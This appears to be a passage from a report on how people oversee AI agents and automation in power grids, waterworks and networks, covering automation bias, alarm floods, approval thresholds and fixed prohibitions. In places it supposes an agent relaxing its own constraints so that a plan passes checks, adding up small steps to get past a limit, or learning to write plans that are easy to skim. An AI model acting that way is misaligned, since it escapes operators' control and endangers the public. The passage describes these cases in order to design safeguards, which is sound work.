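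Safeguards that work separately can also fail together. Facebook's outage began with a maintenance command that a safety program should have blocked, but a bug prevented it from doing so. The company's address servers then lost contact with its data centres. Each server was designed to respond by withdrawing its routes from the internet, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty and that others could take over. This was sensible for one server, but all of them did it at once. A company testing its agents' fallbacks should therefore include a case in which every site needs its fallback at the same time.

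Finally, a limit can block an action that an emergency requires. Spanish power plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment from high voltage, but each disconnection raised the voltage further for everyone else. Some plants had settings stricter than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let the voltage recover. At a waterworks, a limit that normally prevents an overdose could stop an agent from raising the coagulant dose fast enough in a flood.

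Removing the limit would expose the plant to the mistakes the limit was meant to prevent. The engineers could instead set a wider emergency range that the agent cannot use until a named person unlocks it, and that locks again after a set time. Some limits would have to stay fixed even then, such as the dose at which the water becomes unsafe to drink. The person also has to be able to unlock the range in the time available. If the flood reaches the works in ten minutes and the person with authority takes thirty to answer the phone, the engineers need to choose the emergency dose before the rain starts.

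## How well do people supervise automated systems?

Limits and fallback controllers handle the failures that engineers foresaw. Operators must handle the rest, usually after spending the shift watching a system that worked. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people struggle to do this. Designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, yet they leave operators every task they don't know how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hardest, and automation has removed the easier work that operators could have practised on.

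### Skill, awareness and attention

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process oscillate. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only monitored for a long time may become a beginner again, and then has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

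Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to do this, so the "understanding" stage of the time budget takes longer.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms to catch rare faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a water main starts to leak, a controller may speed up the pump to hold the pressure steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump reaches its top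 speed.

Bainbridge thought it impossible for people to check some machines' decisions. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, an operator can't verify each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A dispatcher is in much the same position when reading a restoration plan that an agent drafted in under a minute.

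*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier research, and later tests suggest that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

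Using AI may make doctors worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI for other examinations. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

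The loss of manual skills may go unnoticed for years while experienced staff remain. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

More automation usually improves performance while the automation works. According to the "lumberjack effect", it also makes performance worse when the automation fails, just as a taller tree has farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). The idea comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the automation does more of a given task or takes over a later stage of the work, where the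 stages are, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The results were correlations between rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine experiments). It was also associated with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29), though this result was inconsistent across experiments.

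The pattern was strongest in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed a situation with automation that also chose or carried out the response. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured how people coped with a breakdown. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. Rank correlations measure how consistently results point in one direction, not how large the differences are.

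If the pattern holds in control rooms, ERCOT's forecasts carry less of this risk than Hangzhou's dispatch agent, because dispatchers who use a forecast still practise deciding how to respond to it.

The degree-of-automation trade-off may not hold in complex work settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for it with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room, and reported none. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* compared three levels of automation in simulated railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even when trains were disrupted, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. But disruption on a railway is different from a failure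 of the automation, so this result does not settle the dispute.

The evidence on how well people supervise automation is fairly consistent for simple tasks but conflicting for realistic ones. Utilities can't assume that an operator who works well with a functioning agent will cope when the agent fails.

### Following wrong advice

An AI system can also fail by giving bad advice while appearing to work normally. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in people's use of new AI tools, and says the strength of the bias depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

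*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured automation bias in a simulation of control-room work. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's life-support system, which ran by itself until a valve, sensor or other part failed. One group of 14 diagnosed and managed every fault alone. The other three groups had an automated aid. For one group it only diagnosed the fault, for another it also recommended what to do, and for the third it carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it. The researchers told the students who had an aid that it could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses.

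In the main experiment, the aid first diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Students who used it got almost all of them right, compared with about 91% for students working alone. When the aid then misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students working alone diagnosed the fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. But students who made the mistake spent less time on each reading than those who caught it, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that some looked at the readings without taking them in. A grid company could easily misread the records of such a case, because the log would show that the dispatcher had opened all the right screens before approving the plan.

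Automating more of the response did not significantly change how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. It had a slightly larger effect once the researchers took the aid away. Students whose aid had carried out the response became a little worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while those who had carried out the response themselves improved.

Expertise helps people catch an automated system's mistakes, but it may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated, and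 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate.

Other research with experts is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. Other studies of this kind did detect bias, but it was much weaker. Several of the remaining studies paid online workers to make judgements about matters in which they had no expertise or stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, so they had little reason to take care. A dispatcher has both expertise and a stake in the outcome, so she would probably do better than Manzey's students, but the results with radiologists are a reason for a utility to test this.

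### AI assistants in control rooms

Engineers at the French grid operator RTE argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) that control rooms could not keep adding screens and applications as the grid became more complicated, and proposed rethinking how operators and machines interact. RTE has since worked with railway, telecoms and aviation companies on InteractiveAI, an open-source platform for operator assistants (IRT SystemX, *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems*, 2025).

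The platform is also part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project has defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios that include simulated failures and cyberattacks, and ways to measure operators' workload and trust. Its progress report to September 2025 covers these methods but gives no results for operators.

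A related study at the grid company TenneT does include operators. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions, which forecasts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and suggests switching actions to relieve them. It shows several strategies with evidence for and against each, and the operator makes every decision and carries it out. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part, one at a time, in the control room.

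The operators worked through 11 steps, some with help, and nobody failed. They scored 90 out of 100 on average, although their trust in AI was only moderate, at 69. Three of them then used the tool more freely and rated its usability at 92 and its workload as close to zero. Two of the three had been among the best performers in the first test.

These are good results for an interface, but the tool never gave the operators poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a more stressful situation might produce different results. In Manzey's experiment, the students also did very well until the aid made its first mistake.

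In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant that detected abnormal conditions in a simulated chemical plant and recommended actions. It improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but their awareness of the situation could decline as they came to depend on its guidance. A utility that measured only speed and workload would not detect this decline.

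### Alarm floods

When a pump trips, the control system may raise an alarm for the pump, others for low flow and low pressure, and more as tanks downstream start to empty. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Operators can then struggle to find the alarm that identifies the cause, even though each alarm is correct.

Two widely used documents give alarm rates that one operator can manage. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the US-based International Society of Automation.

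| Situation | Alarms for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | About 1 every 10 minutes, or 150 a day | Acceptable |
| Normal running | About 2 every 10 minutes, or 300 a day | The most an operator can manage |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive |

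ISA-18.2 gives alarm benchmarks for normal running, and EEMUA 191 gives them for an upset. These benchmarks come from engineering experience rather than psychological laws. Under ISA-18.2, a flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes, and a system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. At one alarm a minute, an operator has 60 seconds to notice each problem, work out what it means and respond. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or 25 a minute.

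Before Lingxi, Shenzhen's dispatchers watched 750 signals a day, which by this standard is two and a half times the most an operator can manage. Their current load is well within the benchmark.

Other power companies are interested in similar tools. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, drew on a survey of 109 people in 26 countries and included an alarm-management assistant among its five main examples. It also warned that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI affects operations. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, lists alarm management among the planned uses of its grid assistant, AINETUS.

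### The North American blackout of August 2003

An alarm system can also fail without alerting its operators. This happened on 14 August 2003 at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, though the case involved no AI.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | A software bug stops the alarm program, and operators receive no warning of this |
| 2:41 | The server running the program fails, and a backup takes over |
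| 2:54 | The backup fails too |
| 3:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 | A third line does the same |
| About 3:42 | Operators realise that their alarms are not working |
| 4:05 | Another major line disconnects, and failures begin to spread uncontrollably |
| 4:13 | The cascade is largely over |

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

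FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms, so they thought they had no serious trouble. At 2:32 p.m., a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's system had not reported it. More calls followed, and for some time the operators trusted their screens over the callers. The company's computer technicians knew that the servers had failed and restarted them shortly after 3 p.m., but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

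The regional coordinator, MISO, could have noticed the danger but had a similar problem. To fix an error, an analyst had switched off the automatic schedule of a program that estimates the state of the grid, and then forgot to switch it back on. By the time somebody noticed, the program couldn't produce a usable result because it was missing information about another line.

An hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the start of the cascade. For the first 37 minutes, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had failed, which left them 23 minutes to respond. The official American and Canadian investigation concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 might have prevented the blackout.

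Bainbridge asked 20 years earlier who would notice a failed alarm system, and suggested using "alarms on alarms" if necessary. A simple version is a test signal that travels through the whole system every minute and sets off a separate alarm if it does not arrive. An AI system that filters alarms needs a stricter test, because it may run normally while discarding the wrong messages. Engineers could regularly send it a simulated critical alarm and check that the alarm appears on the dispatcher's screen.

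### How people respond to an agent's requests

Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's ironies also apply to AI agents. An agent's user has to follow its plan, its tools and a stream of text that may come faster than anyone can read, while also approving individual steps. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice at judging it. Their position paper collects other people's research, much of it on programmers and chatbot users. In one study it cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

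Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis, but it is a reason for utilities not to treat approvals as proof that the agent's proposals were good.

The most useful public figures on approvals come from Anthropic, which reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. New users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on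 the loop").

Careful and careless users can both have a 93% approval rate. If 93 of every 100 requests are sensible, a perfect supervisor would approve those 93 and refuse the other seven. Someone who approved 93 at random would have the same rate but catch almost none of the bad requests. A utility therefore needs to know what share of the bad requests its operators refuse, which it can measure only if it knows which requests were bad.

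The approval and interruption rates come from coding and may not transfer to control rooms. A programmer can often undo a bad change, so approving quickly may be a reasonable way to save time. A dispatcher who approves the wrong switching order could cut power to a hospital. That risk, along with her formal training and written procedures, should make her more careful.

But dangerous requests may also be much rarer on a grid than in programming, and people often miss rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. So if an agent makes fewer mistakes, its supervisors could miss a larger share of them.

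### When only some operators have AI

Operators also have to understand what their neighbours are doing. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and gave AI to a growing number of its operators. When performance declined as AI spread, the problem was a mismatch between operators. Those with AI began choosing from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to make sense of these moves and to respond as the grid's performance began to swing. The researchers wrote that the system works well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold".

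Thousands of runs would be too many for human participants, so RAND presumably built the confusion into the model rather than observing it in people. The result shows how such a problem could arise, but not how likely it is or at what level of adoption it would occur in a real grid. The mechanism is plausible because neighbouring control rooms rely on each other to behave predictably, and an action that helps one network may look like a fault from the next.

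An operator may supervise her own agent perfectly and still cause trouble for another operator. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. It also recommends that regulators create places where companies can test AI before deploying it. These tests would catch this problem only if they included neighbouring operators who do not have the AI.

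### Remedies

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is too risky. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular failures. Casner's results suggest that pilots need to practise diagnosis at least as much as handling the controls, and the same may be true of dispatchers. The evidence that practice helps is mostly indirect, since it shows which skills fade but not how much practice would preserve them. Bainbridge also warned that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

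**Experience of the system failing.** Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same simulated life-support system, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to rely on it without checking properly. Telling people that a system can fail seems to help less than letting them see it fail. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns with the help of a simulated AI that got one type of pattern wrong. On that type, participants who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not. The difference was larger in a later phase, at 15% compared with 24%, but people who had never had the AI's help made errors only 6% of the time.

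Mitchell and colleagues propose slipping known errors into an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses several may need a break, a different task or more training. The tests would measure the share of errors that supervisors catch, which approval rates don't show, and would expose supervisors to errors more often. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A utility could reduce this risk by running most of the tests on a simulator. On a live network, separate software would have to block the planted action even if the operator approved it.

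**Fewer and better alerts.** A filter such as Lingxi can help a company meet the alarm benchmarks, but a lower alarm count doesn't show that operators respond better. The company has to test them to find that out. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 participants, in four equal groups, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had the ordinary alarms, the second had a system that removed unimportant ones, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

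An agent's requests need the same treatment as alarms. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting software check whatever requires no judgement and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. The agent should also alert the operator early enough for the alert to be useful. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe a proposal for a grid assistant that warns the operator when it has low confidence in its next action, so that she has time to catch up.

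**Active tasks.** The meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take over matters. GridOptions does this by offering several strategies instead of one to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI, but the TenneT study did not test that. Operators can also record their own decision before they see the agent's. This takes time, so it suits tomorrow's congestion better than a fault that is spreading now. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

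Showing operators what the automation is doing can help those who have lost track of it, but only in some cases. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with automation of individual components. They could not repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures for the operator, which is closer to what an AI agent does. More information about an agent may therefore give operators more to read without helping them supervise it.

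**Monitoring the supervisors.** Companies can look for signs that operators' attention is slipping, such as reviews that get shorter while the requests get more complicated. Amazu and colleagues found that ordinary control-system records, which can include reaction times and how operators handle alarms, contained some useful predictors of whether operators would respond correctly. Using these records is less intrusive than eye trackers or brain sensors. But it is still workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge of such monitoring in general, and managers could use the data to judge staff instead of helping them. Operators who expect a penalty for short reviews could easily keep each request open longer without reading it more carefully.

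## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

Operators have limited attention, and an agent that asks for approval of every action will use it up on requests that don't matter. A company therefore needs intervention thresholds, the levels of risk, uncertainty or deviation at which an action must wait for a person. *Cyber Resilience in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, recommends setting these thresholds in advance according to an action's consequences and reversibility, "not convenience".

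### Harm, error, reversibility and time

The possible harm includes losses on other networks, which the operator may not see. *COGNITO*, a planning tool from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, scores the risk of proposed uses of AI from 1 to 45. It considers nine kinds of consequence, including safety, continuity of service and damage to equipment, and recommends controls in proportion to the risk. But a use such as "manage the pressure" contains many actions, some much riskier than others, so the company also has to sort the actions by risk.

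The likelihood of error depends on the conditions as well as the agent. A dosing model may be nearly always right when the river is at its usual level but often wrong when it floods, so the same change of dose may need approval during a flood but not at other times.

Reversibility is harder to judge on infrastructure than in an office. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, sorts actions into three tiers. The agent carries out safe, reversible actions, such as searches, without asking. After recoverable actions, such as changing a file, it notifies the user, who can undo them. It must wait for approval before doing anything irreversible or high-stakes, including running code with side effects. Nearly every command on a control network has side effects, so under these tiers the operator would have to approve almost everything. A more useful test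 is whether somebody would notice a mistake and undo it before it did harm.

An operator can't usefully approve an action if reviewing it would take longer than the time available. In *A-CPES*, a proposed framework for agents on energy systems, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) base the operator's role on her reaction time, how hard it would be to physically reverse an error, and how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system. For schedule adjustments during the day, they want her to check the agent's work at certain stages. She would have minutes to do this, and the next cycle could correct some errors. They argue that she could not keep up if she had to understand and act on every plan within a 15-minute cycle.

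### Six actions sorted

The arrangements in the last column are judgements about typical cases, not an industry standard.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Time available | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Little until someone acts on it | Small errors are constant, large ones rare | Easy to replace | Hours or days | No approval for the forecast itself |
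| Adjusting a set point within limits | Small if the limits are right | Low in familiar conditions | Usually easy | Minutes or longer | Agent acts while an operator watches |
| Opening a breaker for planned switching | From none to a wide loss of power | Low for routine work, higher after several faults | Quick to close again, but the effects may remain | Minutes to days | Person approves the whole sequence |
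| Changing a chemical dose | Illness, if bad water reaches customers | Higher when the raw water is unusual | Possible until the water leaves the works | Minutes to hours | Agent acts within a normal range; person approves anything outside it; unsafe doses forbidden |
| Rewriting a network route | From one slow link to lost emergency calls | Higher for large or unusual changes | Easy, unless the change locks engineers out | Seconds to hours | Agent makes small changes that undo themselves; person approves the rest |
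| Isolating a government server | Loss of a public service | High when the signs of attack are ambiguous | Easy to reconnect, but missed calls are lost | Seconds to minutes | Agent isolates listed machines; person approves the rest |

A forecast needs more scrutiny when other systems act on it automatically. In Shenzhen, a forecast overload immediately triggers a request for help to the companies in the virtual power plant. There, the company should set a threshold for sending the request, without changing the forecast.

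Whether opening a breaker should wait for approval depends on why it is being opened. A protective relay has to open one immediately after a short circuit, so nobody should have to approve that. An agent opening the same breaker to reroute power usually has time to ask. The operator should see every step of its plan because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, the grid may break a limit during a switching sequence and still pass the N-1 test at the end.

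Some actions need fewer approvals if engineers make them easier to reverse. Routers from Juniper Networks have a command called "commit confirmed", which applies a change and undoes it after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms it. If the change cuts off the engineer's access, she can't confirm it, so the router restores the old settings. An agent could use the same mechanism for small route changes, with an independent test of the network as the confirmation. Undoing a change would not recover calls that failed during the ten minutes.

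The server is the hardest of the six. An intruder may move to another machine within a minute, but isolating the wrong server could stop ambulances or benefit payments. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* contrasts older automation, which carries out responses people have already approved, with agents that choose among several permitted responses based on context. It adds that most systems on critical infrastructure still work under tight rules and human oversight. A government could list the ordinary machines an agent may isolate at once. For a server that runs an essential service, the agent could take a smaller step to delay the intruder, such as blocking new outside connections, while a person decides whether to do more.

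The same approach helps with actions that are too urgent to wait for a person's approval but too dangerous to leave to an agent, a problem that Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme left open. If no smaller step would give a person enough time to decide, a simple protection system that engineers can test thoroughly should take the action instead of the agent.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Suppose an agent proposes an action. The chance that it is wrong is *p*, and a wrong action does harm *H*. A right action brings a benefit *B*. Both *H* and *B* are measured against leaving things as they are. If the agent acts without review, the average result is

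(1 − *p*)·*B* − *p*·*H*

Now add a reviewer. She catches a wrong action with chance *d*, but she also refuses a good one with chance *f*. Her time and the delay cost *C*. The average result becomes

(1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*B* − *p*·(1 − *d*)·*H* − *C*

Subtracting the first result from the second shows that review pays when

*p*·*d*·*H* > *C* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

An action should wait for a person's approval when the harm a reviewer would prevent, on average, is greater than the cost of the review plus the benefit lost when she refuses good actions.

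Take a dosing agent that proposes a dose outside its normal range. All of these numbers are invented:

- 1 in 100 of these proposals is wrong (*p* = 0.01).
- A wrong dose costs £50,000 (*H*), and a right one saves £400 (*B*).
- The operator catches 80% of wrong doses (*d* = 0.8) and refuses 5% of good ones (*f* = 0.05).
- Each review costs £40 (*C*).

The operator's review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £50,000 = £400 of harm per proposal. The review costs £40, and wrongly refused doses cost 0.99 × 0.05 × £400, or about £20, so the net saving is about £340 per proposal.

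Next, suppose the agent sends her so many requests that she catches only 10% of the wrong doses. She now prevents £50 of harm at a cost of about £60, so the review no longer pays. It would be a mistake to conclude that the agent should act alone, as the average result of each option shows:

| Option | Operator catches 80% | Operator catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without review | Loses £104 | Loses £104 |
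| Agent proposes, operator reviews | Gains £236 | Loses £114 |
| Agent may not make this change | £0 | £0 |

When the operator is overloaded, the best option is to stop the agent from making these changes until the company improves the agent or reduces her workload. A company that used only the formula would miss this option, because the formula compares review only with letting the agent act.

The company should let the agent make small adjustments without approval. Suppose a wrong pressure change costs £200, a right one saves £5, and a review costs £10. With the original error and detection rates, the operator would prevent only £1.60 of harm per review. Without review, the agent gains about £3 per change. Each extra request also makes the operator less likely to catch mistakes in the others, so the company should add the resulting losses to *C*.

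### When nobody knows the chance of error

A company rarely knows *p*, especially for a new agent. It can still calculate the value of *p* at which review starts to pay:

*p*\* = (*C* + *f*·*B*) / (*d*·*H* + *f*·*B*)

In the dosing example this is £60 / £40,020, or about 1 in 670. The company needs good evidence of whether the error rate is above or below 1 in 670, but it doesn't need the exact rate. Without that evidence, it should keep the review.

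The value of *p* can also change suddenly. An attacker who feeds false readings to the agent can choose when it makes a mistake, and the company cannot estimate how often that will happen from a year of genuine readings. *H* and *d* are uncertain too, although the company can estimate *d* from tests with planted errors.

### Catastrophic harm and fixed prohibitions

If a mistake could cause £1 billion of damage, its average cost is £1,000 when the chance is one in a million and £100,000 when the chance is one in 10,000. Engineers may be unable to tell these two chances apart, so they could use the formula to justify almost any decision. The formula also treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a series of small losses with the same average cost. A water company can absorb small losses, but savings in later years can't make up for a mass poisoning, and the harm would fall on people other than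 those who saved money on chemicals.

Approval is a weak defence against the worst actions, because an operator who catches 80% of mistakes still lets one in five through. A fixed prohibition is safer. An agent should never be able to set a chemical dose that makes drinking water unsafe, switch off a safety system, change its own limits or erase its records, whatever reasons it gives. People may still need to do some of these things themselves, such as switching off a safety system for maintenance.

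*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks prohibitions first, so no permission can override them. If none applies, the gate looks for a rule that allows the action automatically. It sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody anticipated. The main difficulty is classification. If the categories are too broad, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too narrow, somebody has to maintain a long and complicated list.

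Prohibiting certain commands may not be enough for an agent that plans. Suppose no switching plan can keep every line and transformer within its limits after a storm. The agent might remove one transformer's limit and find a plan that satisfies all the others. Software that checks the plan against the agent's revised limits will find nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the agent using authority that nobody gave it. They propose that people decide beforehand which constraints the agent may relax, and that a separate safety layer check how the agent has defined the problem rather than the resulting action.

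### Small actions that add up

An agent that may raise a dose by 2% without approval can double it in 35 steps. Each step passes the formula because it would do little harm alone. The agent can do this without intending to evade the limit. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate when an agent repeatedly observes, acts and updates its memory.

A cumulative limit deals with this. Let *x* be the current value and *a* the last value that a person approved. The agent may act alone only while

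|*x* − *a*| ≤ *L*

where *L* is the largest total change allowed. The company has to measure from the last approved value. If it measured from the last value the agent chose, every step would start a new count. Joo and Kim's safety layer also limited the total change.

Whether an action needs approval can depend on its combined effect with other actions. A government might let a security agent isolate one server automatically but require approval for the fifth within an hour, because the first four may have been backups for each other. The actions can also come from different agents. In an electricity market, two agents could each promise the same battery's power to a different buyer. Zhang and colleagues propose a ledger that ties every promise to a specific physical resource, so that nobody can promise it twice. Each promise might look sensible to the person approving it, and they would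 find the conflict only by checking the ledger.

### Letting the system ask when it is unsure

The threshold can depend on how uncertain the system is about a particular case, as well as on the type of action. A dosing agent might act alone when its estimated chance of error is below *p*\* and wait for the operator's approval when it is above. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of decisions with an estimated 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong. A language model can express great confidence in a false statement, so engineers have to compare its estimates with actual outcomes.

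**Learning to defer** also takes the person's abilities into account. *Predict Responsibly* (David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, 2018) describes a system trained on past cases for which engineers know both the right answer and a human expert's decision. The system either answers each case itself and receives a penalty if it is wrong, or defers to the expert and receives a penalty if the expert is wrong. The designers may add a fixed penalty to each deferral to account for the expert's time. The system learns to choose whichever option is likely to bring the smaller penalty.

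A system trained to defer to experts may handle a case itself despite being quite uncertain, if the expert would probably do worse, and may hand over a case it usually gets right because the expert is better still. But its training data describe experts under particular conditions. If the system defers 50 cases during a storm to an operator who used to see five a day, she may not perform as she did in the training data. Grid companies would also have few examples of the rare emergencies in which deferral matters most.

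**Conformal prediction** turns a single forecast into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Suppose a water company's agent forecasts tomorrow's demand to decide how much to pump tonight, and the company wants a range that contains the actual demand at least 90% of the time.

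1. Engineers take 99 past days that they did not use to train the model.
2. They calculate how far the forecast was from the actual demand on each day.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 4 million litres.
4. They add and subtract this amount from each new forecast. A forecast of 100 million litres becomes a range from 96 to 104 million.

If the company can supply at most 106 million litres, the agent can go ahead, because the whole forecast range is below that. If the forecast is 103 million instead, the range reaches 107 million, so the agent asks the operator.

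In general, with *n* past cases and an accepted error rate α, engineers use the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This coverage guarantee holds even if the forecasting model is poor, but a poor model gives wide ranges, so the agent will ask for approval more often.

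The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information, so tomorrow could just as well have been any of the past days. The assumption fails when a new data centre opens or a heatwave breaks records. An agent can also break it by changing the process it forecasts.

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all days. If 5% of days are heatwaves, the range could be right on 93% of ordinary days and only 33% of heatwave days and still reach 90% overall, so an operator who relied on the 90% figure in a heatwave could be badly misled. The range could also be right less than 90% of the time on the days when the agent chooses to act alone.

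Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method widens the predicted range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, which brings the long-run miss rate back to the target. But it adapts only after a miss, so it is better suited to forecasts, where a miss does little harm, than to chemical doses.

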